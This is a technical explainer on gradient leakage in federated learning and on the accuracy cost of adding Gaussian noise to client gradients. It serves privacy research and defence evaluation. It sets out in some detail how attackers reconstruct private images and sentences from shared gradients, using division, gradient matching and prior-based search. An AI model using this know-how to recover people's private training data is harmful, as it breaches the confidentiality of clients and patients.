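# Gaussian Noise as a Defence Against Gradient Leakage: Its Accuracy Cost and Why the Noise Level Is Hard to Set

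## How can a shared gradient reveal private data, and what is the noise defence?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held separately by many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client keeps its own data and sends a central server only the change to the model computed from that data. An observer who sees this change can sometimes use it to reconstruct the original photograph or sentence. The simplest defence is for the client to add random numbers, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, to everything it sends. Larger random numbers hide more but make the server's model less accurate, and the right size depends on the data, the model and the attacker.

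### A round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) proposed and named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private to upload. Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current weights w, the model's adjustable numbers, to a selection of clients. Each client runs the model on its own examples and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. It then computes the gradient g of the loss. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.

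In the basic version, FedSGD, the client returns g straight away. The server averages the gradients, giving client k a share n_k/n equal to its share of the examples, and moves the weights a small step η against the average:

w_new = w − η Σ (n_k/n) g_k

In FedAvg, which needs less communication than FedSGD, each client takes several gradient steps on its own data before it reports the total change. Most research on leakage assumes FedSGD, which is easier to attack.

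McMahan and his co-authors expected the arrangement to help privacy, because an update can never hold more information than the data behind it and, they thought, would generally hold much less. But they noted that if a model represents a text only by the words that occur in it, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Regulators have since become more cautious. In a briefing on federated learning, the European Union (2025) warns against treating the exchanged updates as anonymous.

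### The attacker

The standard attacker is an "honest but curious" server. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a server that runs the protocol correctly but stores and analyses each client's update separately. It knows the architecture and the weights because it sent them out, and it may not alter either to make the attack easier. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) also considers an eavesdropper on the connection between client and server.

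Reconstruction is far easier for a malicious server that tampers with the model. Geiping and colleagues call it "near-trivial", since the server could insert a layer that copies the input into the gradient. Clients can check for such changes, though, and the noise defence is usually tested against an attacker who leaves the model unchanged.

### Exact recovery by division

For one common type of layer the attacker needs only a division. In a fully connected layer every neuron receives every input value. A neuron with input x, weights w and bias b computes z = w·x + b. Write δ for the neuron's output error, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to z. The chain rule gives

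- weight gradient: ∂L/∂w = δx
- bias gradient: ∂L/∂b = δ

The client sends both the weight gradient δx and the bias gradient δ, so an attacker can divide the first by the second to recover the input x. Suppose the private input is three pixels, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and δ is −0.4. The weight gradient is then (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20), and dividing each of its entries by −0.4 returns the pixels exactly. This works whenever δ is not zero, and the attacker doesn't need the label or any knowledge of the rest of the network.

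Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, established the result for a single neuron. Geiping and colleagues extended it to any stack of fully connected layers that contains a bias. But most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and have a fully connected layer only at the end. There the division returns the features that enter the last layer, which reveal something about the image but are not the image itself.

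Averaging gradients over several examples also makes the inputs harder to recover. *ARES* (2026) shows that if two images activate the same neuron, the ratio becomes (δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂)/(δ₁ + δ₂), a weighted average of the inputs. The weights sum to one but can be negative. With δ₁ = 0.3 and δ₂ = −0.1 they are 1.5 and −0.5, so a pixel with value 0.8 in one image and 0.2 in the other comes out as 1.1, above the maximum of 1.

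This protection is weaker than it looks because many networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs zero and passes no gradient back when z is negative. If a neuron is active for only one image in the batch, that image can still be recovered exactly from the neuron's gradient. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recover every image they can this way and subtract its contribution from the gradient. Some neurons that were active for two images now have only one image's contribution left, so the procedure can repeat. On a two-layer network with 1,000 first-layer neurons and ordinary random weights, they recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The method needs a network that starts with a fully connected layer, and it needs accurate arithmetic because one wrong subtraction corrupts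 every later recovery.

### Recovery by gradient matching

Networks that begin with convolutions call for a search. The attacker holds the same model as the client and can therefore compute the gradient that any guessed input would have produced. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, turned this into an algorithm:

1. Draw a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′ at random.
2. Run them through the model and compute their gradient g′.
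3. Measure the squared distance between g′ and the client's gradient g.
4. Compute how that distance changes with each pixel of x′ and each entry of y′, and adjust both to shrink it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the two gradients agree.

The loop resembles ordinary training, except that it updates the data and keeps the weights fixed. Zhu and colleagues ran up to 1,200 iterations per image and obtained near-copies of small photographs, including faces. They also recovered most of three sentences from the gradients of BERT, a language model. Their conditions favoured the attacker. The weights were random, and they replaced ReLU with the smooth sigmoid function because step 4 requires second derivatives. The attack failed on batches larger than 8 or images larger than 64 × 64 pixels.

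Later attacks keep the loop and change its parts. They generally minimise an objective of the form

x̂ = arg minₓ D(∇L(x, y), g) + λR(x)

Here D is a distance between gradients, R is the image prior, which penalises inputs that do not look like natural images, and λ sets the prior's weight. The attacker usually recovers the label y first, in a separate step. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the final layer's output error for a class is the predicted probability of that class, minus one if it is the true class. For a single example, only the true class has a negative error, so the attacker can identify the label from the signs.

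Geiping and colleagues defined D as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They reasoned that a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the image. For R they used total variation, the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which is low for smooth pictures and high for static. With these changes the attack worked on full-size ImageNet photographs and trained, 152-layer networks.

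Newer priors are themselves trained models. In the formulation of *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), the attacker searches over the short code that an image generator takes as input, so there are far fewer candidates and each already looks like a photograph. However, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that a generator with fixed parameters returns an image similar in content to the private one, not the private image itself.

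Matching takes little compute. Huang and colleagues report that it takes about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a batch of CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs. It is also less reliable than division. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, reconstructions got worse with larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and better-trained weights, and FedAvg with many local steps resisted the attack without any added defence. Geiping and colleagues had earlier found local steps less of an obstacle. They recovered a single image with no loss of quality after 100 local steps, though from an untrained network.

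### How researchers measure leakage

Judging a defence requires a measure of how closely the attacker's copy matches the original image. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses MSE on a logarithmic scale in decibels. For pixels between 0 and 1 it equals −10 log₁₀(MSE), so an MSE of 0.01 is 20 dB and an MSE of 0.0001 is 40 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures how far apart the two images' features are inside a trained vision network and equals 0 for identical images. A successful attack has high PSNR and SSIM and low MSE and LPIPS.

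On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Geiping and colleagues found that the older squared-distance attack averaged 46 dB against a small untrained network with smooth activations, which is close to a perfect copy, but only 6.9 dB against a trained ResNet, a deep convolutional network. The cosine attack scored 18 dB and 14 dB in the same two settings. In a separate test on ten images, replacing the cosine with squared distance lowered the score from 20.1 to 15.1 dB. Removing the total-variation prior lowered it by less than 0.2 dB, well within measurement error, so an attacker with an exact gradient evidently gains little from such a simple prior.

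Without a defence, Huang and colleagues measured an average LPIPS of 0.19 on single images and 0.45 on batches of 32. Combining two defences, neither of them noise, made the copies almost unrecognisable and raised the figure for batches of 32 to 0.73.

None of these scores measures privacy directly. In Geiping's experiments, reconstructions from a trained ResNet looked better than those from an untrained one, although their PSNR was six decibels lower. *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) similarly argues that MSE is a poor indicator of leakage when the recovered images are very noisy. Averages can also hide leaks of individual images. When Geiping and colleagues attacked a batch of 100 images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a handful clearly showed the object. Huang and colleagues therefore report the best reconstruction as well as the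 mean, and for single undefended images the best LPIPS was 0.02.

Exact attacks can instead be measured by their reconstruction rate, the share of a batch that the attacker recovers. The 94–100% reported by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi is such a rate. For attacks that return approximate copies, the rate is meaningful only if the threshold for counting a copy as recovered is also given.

### The plain noise defence

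Both kinds of attack start from the client's gradient, and the noise defence spoils that starting point. Instead of g the client sends

g̃ = g + n, with n drawn from N(0, σ²I)

N(0, σ²I) denotes Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every entry of the gradient. In every round, the client computes the gradient and adds new noise before sending it, because the server is the suspected attacker. Noise that the server added after receiving g could protect clients from outsiders who later see the model, but not from the server. The server cannot subtract the client's noise because it does not know which random numbers the client drew, and it averages the noisy gradients as if they were clean.

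The noise level σ is the standard deviation, the typical size of the random number added to one entry. Many papers give the variance σ² instead, and a variance of 0.01 is a σ of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues tested noise against their own attack with variances from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹, or σ from 0.01 to about 0.32. Their introduction recommends noise with a "scale" above 10⁻², but only the experimental section makes clear that this figure is a variance. A reader who took it for σ would add noise ten times too small.

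The plain defence does not bound the size of a gradient, so an unusual example can produce one large enough to stand out from any fixed level of noise. It therefore does not provide differential privacy, a formal limit on how much one person's data can change what is released. DP-SGD, the training method that inspired the defence, first clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and scales the noise to that length, which allows it to guarantee privacy against every attack, including untested ones.

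## How does the noise level change what an attacker can reconstruct?

Adding noise to the gradient makes the attacker's reconstruction approximate instead of exact. The error depends on σ, but equally on the size of the gradient and on how many noisy gradient entries contain information about the same input.

### One neuron with noise

In the division attack on a single neuron, the attacker now receives δx + n₁ instead of the weight gradient δx, and δ + n₂ instead of the bias gradient δ, where n₁ and n₂ are independent draws of the noise. Dividing the first by the second gives

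x̂ = (δx + n₁) / (δ + n₂) ≈ x + (n₁ − x·n₂) / δ

The approximation holds while σ is well below |δ|. The variances of the two noise terms add, so the typical error in a pixel is

σ√(1 + x²) / |δ|

For a dark pixel (x near 0) this is σ/|δ|, and for a white pixel (x = 1) it is 1.41 times as much.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and σ is 0.01. Dark pixels are then off by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is an MSE of 0.01 or a PSNR of 20 dB. The reconstruction is grainy, but its subject is usually still clear. With σ = 0.001, the error falls to 0.01, the PSNR rises to 40 dB, and the reconstruction is hard to tell from the original. If σ is 0.01 but δ is only 0.001, the formula gives an error of about 10, ten times the range from black to white. The bias gradient is also mostly noise, so the attacker may divide by a number with the wrong sign, and the result is useless.

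Multiplying σ and δ by the same factor leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so the effect of σ depends on its size relative to the gradient. The same σ of 0.01 therefore ruins one reconstruction and leaves another recognisable.

The noise on the bias, n₂, hinders the attacker less than the formula suggests. All the pixels share one bias entry, so n₂ scales them all by the same factor and changes only the image's brightness, which the attacker can correct by eye. The graininess in the reconstruction comes from n₁, which differs from pixel to pixel.

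Since δ measures how wrong the model's output was, it varies widely between examples. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) added the same noise to the gradients of 1,000 neurons and divided each weight gradient by its bias gradient. Neurons with longer gradients yielded images with a higher signal-to-noise ratio. In their experiments on film reviews, recovery sometimes failed because the model already classified the text correctly and its gradient was close to zero. Their server was malicious and had set the weights to make extraction easier, but this does not change how noise affects the division.

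Batching also shrinks the signal. The loss is normally averaged over the batch, so each image's δ is divided by the batch size while σ stays the same. An image with δ = 0.1 on its own has δ = 0.00625 in a batch of 16, and at σ = 0.01 the typical error rises from 0.1 to 1.6.

### Averaging the noise away

A layer has many neurons, and several may respond to the same image. Each gives a separate noisy copy, and the noise is independent from copy to copy, so the attacker can average. A copy from neuron j has variance of about σ²/δⱼ², so the best average weights it by δⱼ². The typical error for dark pixels is then

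σ / √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_K²)

With 100 neurons that all have δ = 0.1, the error at σ = 0.01 drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and the PSNR rises from 20 to 40 dB. The client would need ten times as much noise to bring the error back to 0.1.

Boenisch and colleagues carried this out on CIFAR-10. Each user's own noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01. In batches of 100, the same image could appear alone in up to 70 of the 1,000 neurons because the server had tampered with the weights. The server did not know which neurons held which image, so it discarded the noisiest copies, grouped the rest by similarity and averaged each group. The images became visibly cleaner as the groups grew.

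When each neuron responds to several images, the attacker can still use the fact that all the neurons in a layer mix the same few inputs. In a batch of 16 images of 3,072 numbers each, every row of the noise-free weight gradient lies in a space of at most 16 dimensions, while the noise spreads over all 3,072. The attacker can estimate the smaller space and discard most of the noise outside it. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) do this by dividing each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient and weighting the result by the square of the bias gradient. This is the δⱼ² weighting above, with the observed bias gradient in place of δⱼ. They found it necessary once the gradients were noisy.

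Noise hides the exact batch size, which an attacker could otherwise read from the number of dimensions, but this hinders the attacker only slightly. In Bouros and Liavas's noise-free tests on CIFAR-10, an attacker who assumed 32 images when there were 16 did better than one who assumed the right number, with an LPIPS of 0.03 against 0.16 (lower is better) for one version of the attack. Bouros and Liavas scored only the best 16 images, reasoning that an attacker can spot and discard bad ones.

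Noise as large as the gradient entries can still fail to prevent reconstruction because averaging reduces its effect. *SPEAR++* (2025) describes an attack on fully connected layers that reached 32 dB on batches of 20 images, with noise about as large as the median gradient entry. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) set σ to the 95th percentile of the absolute values in a client's update, multiplied by a factor σ₀. The most exposed client had trained on a single chest X-ray, and its reconstructions resembled that X-ray more than an average X-ray did until σ₀ reached about 25. The image could still be partly recovered under noise many times larger than most entries because the network, a ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, and even a little information in each entry adds up.

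Reusing the same data also weakens the protection. If a client computes gradients of one image in T rounds and adds new noise each time, the attacker has T noisy observations, and the error can fall by a factor of up to √T. The gain is usually smaller because δ shrinks as the model learns the image. Still, a σ that hides an image in one round may not hide it over a hundred.

Averaging helps the attacker only if the noisy copies come from the client. An attacker who knows σ can also simulate the noise, add it to the guessed gradients and average over many draws, but this makes the mismatch slightly worse. *SVDefense* (2025) calculates that averaging over n simulated draws adds a variance of σ²/n to the σ² already present from the client's noise.

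### The best possible attacker

Where division is impossible, attackers use gradient matching instead. In *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) worked out the best search. Their attacker knows the defence, including σ, and has a prior p(x), a probability distribution over possible inputs. The attack succeeds if the reconstruction lies within a fixed distance r of the private input. The best choice is therefore the point most likely to be within r of the private input, given the noisy gradient g̃. When r is small, this is the most probable input given g̃.

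By Bayes' rule, the probability of x given g̃ is proportional to p(g̃|x)·p(x). Under Gaussian noise the attacker knows the first factor exactly, and taking logarithms gives the quantity to minimise:

‖g̃ − ∇L(x, y)‖² / (2σ²) − log p(x)

Multiplying the negative log posterior by 2σ² gives the general attack objective, D + λR, where D is Zhu and colleagues' squared distance, R = −log p(x) is the image prior, and λ = 2σ². The correct weight on the prior grows with the square of the noise level, so an attacker should weight the prior 100 times as heavily at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 0.01. With very little noise, the gradient determines the reconstruction, but with very heavy noise the attacker returns the most likely image under the prior, whatever the client's photograph was.

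Most earlier attacks fit this scheme but make different assumptions. Zhu and colleagues implicitly treat all images as equally likely, and the cosine distance that Geiping and colleagues use corresponds to non-Gaussian noise.

Balunović and colleagues tested how much the right assumptions help an attacker. They added noise of σ = 0.1 to the gradients of a small convolutional network and attacked 100 images, one at a time. Before training, their attack averaged 19.6 dB on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 21.9 dB on CIFAR-10. After 500 training steps, it averaged 16.1 and 17.9 dB. The plain squared-distance attack is mathematically the same as theirs in this setting, so the difference between their scores, at most 0.7 dB, is a rough measure of the experimental error. The cosine attack also came within 0.7 dB, so the choice of distance mattered little under plain Gaussian noise.

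The choice of attack mattered more when the client also set a random half of the gradient entries to zero before adding noise. On CIFAR-10 before training, the attack that accounted for the zeros scored 20.7 dB, compared with 18.7 dB for cosine and 16.6 dB for squared distance. Someone who tested this defence with squared distance alone would conclude that zeroing gave about 5 dB of protection, but it gave only about 1 dB against an attacker who accounted for the zeros.

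The formula for λ is exact only if the prior is right, and the total-variation prior in these experiments is crude. Balunović and colleagues therefore multiplied λ by a factor that they tuned along with the other settings, trying about 500 combinations per attack. They report that success depended heavily on these choices. They chose the factor's range by the PSNR it produced, which requires the original images, so a real attacker would have to tune on substitute images. Adding a penalty for pixel values outside the range 0 to 1 improved the squared-distance attack by 0.1 dB under plain noise and by 0.5 dB with zeroing. Priors learned from large image collections can improve reconstruction considerably more.

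### Measured reconstructions as σ rises

In *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct photographs of faces from the gradients of a convolutional network at four noise levels. Their attack uses an image generator as its prior.

| Variance σ² | Noise level σ | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
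| no noise | 0 | 41.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 28.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 24.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 9.0 |

In the single-neuron formula, each tenfold increase in variance lowers the attacker's score by 10 dB. The measured drops were smaller and uneven, at 4, 9 and 6 dB. Laplacian noise, which has heavier tails, gave scores within half a decibel of these at the same variance. The scores probably overstate what an attacker could recover, because Meng and colleagues report the best image from each run. After that point the search drifted towards an image that fitted the noise, and an attacker without the original image would not know when to stop.

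At the same σ of 0.1, Balunović and colleagues recovered CIFAR-10 images at 22 dB before training and 18 dB after 500 steps. The networks and images differ between the studies, so σ alone does not determine how well an attacker can reconstruct the images. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* reports a similar test on vision transformers, in which noise of σ = 0.1 clearly degraded the reconstructions and σ = 0.01 degraded them much less.

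Hatamizadeh and colleagues directly observed the drift towards the prior in an attack that started from an average of public chest X-rays, which had an SSIM of 0.37 with the private X-ray. As the noise increased, the reconstructions moved away from the private image and towards the average. The researchers suggest that a noise level could count as safe once the reconstruction is no closer to the original than the starting image was. For the single-image client in round 90 of training, this happened at σ = 0.01. Without this comparison, an SSIM of 0.37 would look like partial leakage, even though the attacker's starting image already had that score.

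Even when no noise is added to the gradient, an attacker can end up relying on the starting image if the gradient holds little information. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) started its attacks from copies of the private image corrupted by varying amounts. The attacks recovered the private image from every starting point on two networks (Swin-T and SwinV2-T), but on three others only from starting points already close to it.

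### A lower bound on the attacker's error

Experiments cover only the attacks that someone has tried. Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024), in *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, derived a minimum error for every attack, which they use to decide which gradient entries should get more noise. Let the input x have m numbers, and let G be the matrix of derivatives ∂g/∂x, which gives the change in each gradient entry when one input number changes slightly. Write ‖G‖² for the sum of its squared entries. The derivation has five steps:

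1. Under Gaussian noise, the derivative of log p(g̃|x) with respect to x is Gᵀ(g̃ − g)/σ².
2. The covariance of this derivative is GᵀG/σ². Statisticians call it the Fisher information, and it measures how sharply the noisy gradient pins down x. Its diagonal sums to ‖G‖²/σ².
3. The same calculation on log p(x) gives the prior's information matrix, which measures how much the attacker knows beforehand. If every pixel is independently Gaussian with standard deviation τ, this matrix has 1/τ² along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
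4. The Bayesian Cramér–Rao inequality states that the expected squared error is at least the sum of the diagonal of the inverse of the total information, averaged over inputs.
5. Replacing the prior's matrix with its largest eigenvalue λ_max in every direction can only lower this value. The reciprocals of m positive numbers also add up to at least m² divided by the sum of the numbers.

Together these give

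E‖x̂ − x‖² ≥ m² / (E‖G‖²/σ² + m·λ_max)

Chen and colleagues' version of the theorem uses d, the number of model parameters, where the proof requires m. The proof also describes λ as the smallest eigenvalue, but step 5 works only with the largest. Either mistake would make the guaranteed error too large, and the first would inflate it greatly because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) sets up the same problem with separate symbols for the two dimensions.

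The bound reproduces the single-neuron result. If the attacker knows δ, the weight gradient δx changes by δ for each unit change in a pixel, so ‖G‖² = mδ². With a flat prior, λ_max is zero and the squared error per pixel is at least σ²/δ². The division attack has an error of σ/|δ| on dark pixels, which matches this bound when squared, so no attacker without a prior can do better on those pixels. With K neurons, ‖G‖² becomes m(δ₁² + … + δ_K²), which gives the averaging formula. Independent rounds combine in the same way, because Fisher information adds across independent noisy releases. *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample* (2026) uses the same property for a client that releases two noisy quantities about one record.

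Adding a prior changes the picture at high noise. Suppose that pixels vary around the average image with a standard deviation of 0.25, so that λ_max = 1/0.25² = 16. For δ = 0.1 the figures are:

| σ | Division attack, dark pixels | Best attacker with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40 dB | 40.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 20 dB | 20.6 dB |
| 0.1 | unusable | 12.3 dB |
| 1 | unusable | 12.0 dB |

The reconstruction error levels off at the spread of the prior. Beyond σ = 0.1, extra noise adds almost no protection, because the attacker is already returning little more than the average image, which scores 12 dB without any gradient. This also casts doubt on very low scores in experiments. Meng and colleagues' attack fell to 9 dB at the highest noise level. If their faces vary about as much as the pixels in this example, an average face would have scored higher. The attack would then have given the gradient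 too much weight, and an attacker who weighted the prior correctly would score above 9 dB.

The levelling off is also why the bound needs its Bayesian form. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) applies the ordinary Cramér–Rao inequality to reconstruction. That inequality covers only unbiased attackers, whose copies would average out to the true image over many draws of the noise, and its minimum error grows without limit as σ rises. Every attacker with a prior is biased towards likely images, so the ordinary inequality doesn't cover them. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) makes this objection and uses the Bayesian inequality instead, which holds for any attacker.

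### Where the bound falls short

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight, meaning the true minimum error can be much larger. Most of the slack comes from step 5, which averages the information over all pixels. Suppose the gradient reveals half of the pixels almost perfectly, with information of 10,000 each, and the other half hardly at all, with information of 1 each. Step 4 then gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the average error per pixel, but step 5 reduces that bound to 0.0002. A low bound is therefore no evidence that an attack will succeed.

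A high value also provides only limited reassurance because it describes the average over the data distribution. An unusual image with a large gradient can leak even when the average looks safe.

The sensitivity ‖G‖ still gives some indication of how well an attack can reconstruct the data. Meng and colleagues estimated a closely related quantity for six networks and found 0.17 for a ResNet-18 and between 9 and 53 for the other five. Without noise, their attack on faces reached only 11 dB against the ResNet-18 but 41 to 45 dB against the others. Among those five, however, higher sensitivity did not reliably mean better reconstructions.

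The bound also shares MSE's weakness as a measure of leakage. A photograph that is uniformly 0.2 too bright has a PSNR of only 14 dB but is still easy to recognise. Conversely, when images all look alike, a reconstruction can score fairly well without revealing whose image it is. Hatamizadeh and colleagues note that a chest X-ray with an SSIM of about 0.5 was still unrecognisable as the patient's.

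The bound does not apply to text, because it requires inputs that vary continuously, and words do not. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. When Boenisch and colleagues extracted these lists from noisy gradients, the numbers were slightly wrong, so the researchers replaced each list with that of the nearest word in the vocabulary. This often removed the noise entirely and recovered the user's original sentence.

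## Why does noise on the gradients cost accuracy?

Neither the server nor an attacker can remove the noise a client adds to its gradients, so the noise goes into the model. The noise has mean zero, so the expected noisy gradient equals the true gradient. But training takes a limited number of steps, and the noise adds a random error to the direction of each one. The variance of these errors lowers the model's accuracy.

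### The one-step inequality

Suppose K clients each add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of their gradients, and the server averages the gradients with equal weights. Let g be the average of the clean gradients and d the number of model parameters. Averaging K independent draws divides the variance by K, so each entry of the server's average contains noise of variance σ²/K.

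The harm this does depends on how sharply the loss F curves. Optimisation theory usually assumes that F is M-smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most M for each unit of distance the weights move. From this assumption *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) derives a bound on the effect of one noisy step. For Gaussian noise the argument runs as follows:

1. For any update direction u, smoothness gives F(w − ηu) ≤ F(w) − η g·u + (Mη²/2)‖u‖².
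2. Here u is g plus the averaged noise. The noise has mean zero, so g·u averages to ‖g‖².
3. The squared length ‖u‖² averages to ‖g‖² + σ²d/K. The cross term between gradient and noise averages to zero, and each of the d noise entries adds σ²/K. The convergence proof in *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Low-Noise* (2022) rests on the same two facts.

The expected change in the loss therefore satisfies

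E[F(w_new)] − F(w) ≤ −η‖g‖² + (Mη²/2)(‖g‖² + σ²d/K)

The term −η‖g‖² is the progress from moving downhill, and noise doesn't change it. The other terms arise because the loss surface is curved, so the slope changes along the step. This contributes Mη²‖g‖²/2 even without noise. Noise adds Mη²σ²d/(2K), which grows with the square of both the step size and the noise level. The noise term doesn't depend on ‖g‖, so it stays the same size when the gradient shrinks late in training.

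Noise would reduce accuracy very little if the loss had no curvature. Chen and colleagues measure its effect on the slope term alone. There, the progress from a single client's noisy gradient averages η‖g‖² with a standard deviation of ησ‖g‖. For a gradient of length 1 and σ = 0.01, progress varies by only 1% from step to step, however many parameters the model has. Nearly all the damage comes from noise that pushes the weights sideways, in directions where the loss curves upward.

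### Smaller steps and an earlier stall

The inequality guarantees a fall in the expected loss only if the step size is below (2/M)·r, where

r = ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + σ²d/K)

is the gradient's share of the update's expected squared length. Without noise r is 1. The best step size is half the limit, r/M, and the guaranteed fall is then r‖g‖²/(2M). If the noise has nine times the squared length of the gradient, r is 0.1, so the server must take steps a tenth as long and each step achieves a tenth as much.

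Most training runs don't adjust the step size to the noise in this way. With a fixed η well below 1/M, the two sides of the inequality balance when

‖g‖² ≈ Mησ²d / (2K)

Once the squared gradient has fallen to this value, the bound no longer guarantees progress, and the weights tend to jitter instead of settling. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least c in every direction, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* proves that the expected loss is eventually no more than about ηMσ²d/(2cK) above the minimum. Halving the step size halves this gap but doubles the number of rounds needed to reach it.

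Noise with a constant σ hurts most near the end of training. *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that gradients shrink as the model learns, so the same noise becomes excessive in later rounds and harms both accuracy and convergence. The early gradients are large enough to withstand the noise, and they also reveal the most about the data.

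### The signal in a ResNet-18 gradient

A ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, so at σ = 0.01 the noise vector typically has a length of σ√d, or about 33. If the gradient has length 1, the cosine of the angle between it and its noisy version is about 1/√(1 + σ²d/K), which is √r. For one client (K = 1), the cosine is about 0.03, so the noisy gradient is almost perpendicular to the true one.

| σ | Length of one client's noise | Cosine, 1 client | Cosine, 100 clients |
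|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 3.3 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 332 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

Averaging over 100 clients has the same effect as cutting σ tenfold. At σ = 0.01, it raises the cosine from 0.03 to 0.29 and r from about 1/1,100 to 1/12, so the best step size is 12 times smaller than without noise instead of 1,100 times smaller.

The stall point differs in the same way. If Mη = 0.1, a moderate step, progress with one client stalls at a gradient length of about 7.4, so a model whose gradient starts at length 1 has no guarantee of improving. With 100 clients, progress stalls at about 0.74, so the model has a little room to improve.

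### Clients, batches, step size and rounds

The attacker works on one client's gradient, which has noise σ, while the model learns from the average over K clients, which has noise σ/√K. Adding clients therefore improves the model without weakening any client's protection. Equally, 100 clients can each add ten times as much noise as a single client would, with the same effect on the model. In *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy*, Bhaskar, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) proved that the averaged model approaches the model trained without noise as the number of clients grows. Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images supported this.

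Averaging reduces the noise less when clients hold unequal amounts of data. If the server weights client k by its share p_k of the examples, the variance of the averaged noise is σ²Σp_k². If one of 100 clients holds half the data, the sum is about 0.25, the same as for four clients with equal amounts of data.

The other is disagreement between clients. The ResNet-18 example assumes that the averaged gradient has length 1, which requires the clients' gradients to point the same way. If each has length 1 but the cosine between any two is only 0.1, the average of 100 has length 0.33, and its cosine with the noisy version falls from 0.29 to 0.10. Averaging therefore takes more clients to give the same benefit when their data are very different.

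Larger batches help indirectly by allowing less noise, because batching shrinks each image's share of the gradient. With batches of B images, a client can use a σ that is B times smaller without reducing the division attack's error, provided that only one image activates the neuron. The noise term in the inequality then falls by a factor of B². DP-SGD scales its noise the same way, since it adds noise to the sum of the examples' gradients and then divides by B.

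The step size can't grow in proportion to the batch size, because curvature limits it even when the gradient is exact. With larger batches, a client with a fixed dataset also takes fewer steps per pass through its data.

Smaller steps reduce the noise penalty because the penalty scales with η² while progress scales with η. Two steps of size η/2 make roughly the same progress as one step of size η, with half the total penalty. However, the extra round gives the attacker another observation.

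This makes the number of rounds T harder to choose. For losses that need not be convex, the 2016 review bounds the squared gradient averaged over a run. With σ as the only source of noise the bound is

Mησ²d/K + 2Δ/(ηT)

where Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The step size that minimises it is √(2ΔK/(TMσ²d)), provided this is no larger than 1/M, and the bound then equals 2√(2ΔMσ²d/(KT)). Doubling σ halves the best step size, and offsetting it takes four times as many clients or four times as many rounds.

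More rounds help only while σ stays fixed. Because the attacker can average over rounds, σ may have to grow with √T to keep an image equally safe for the whole run. In that case, T cancels from the bound with a tuned step size, and extra rounds don't help. If σ grows this way but the step size is fixed, the noise term grows with T while the other term shrinks, so the bound is lowest at an intermediate number of rounds.

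Wei, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* that differentially private training has a best number of rounds when clients add noise to their trained weights before uploading them. *Balancing Privacy and Performance for Private Federated Learning Algorithms* (2023) gives an explicit formula for the best number of rounds on strongly convex problems and shows that there is also a best number of local steps.

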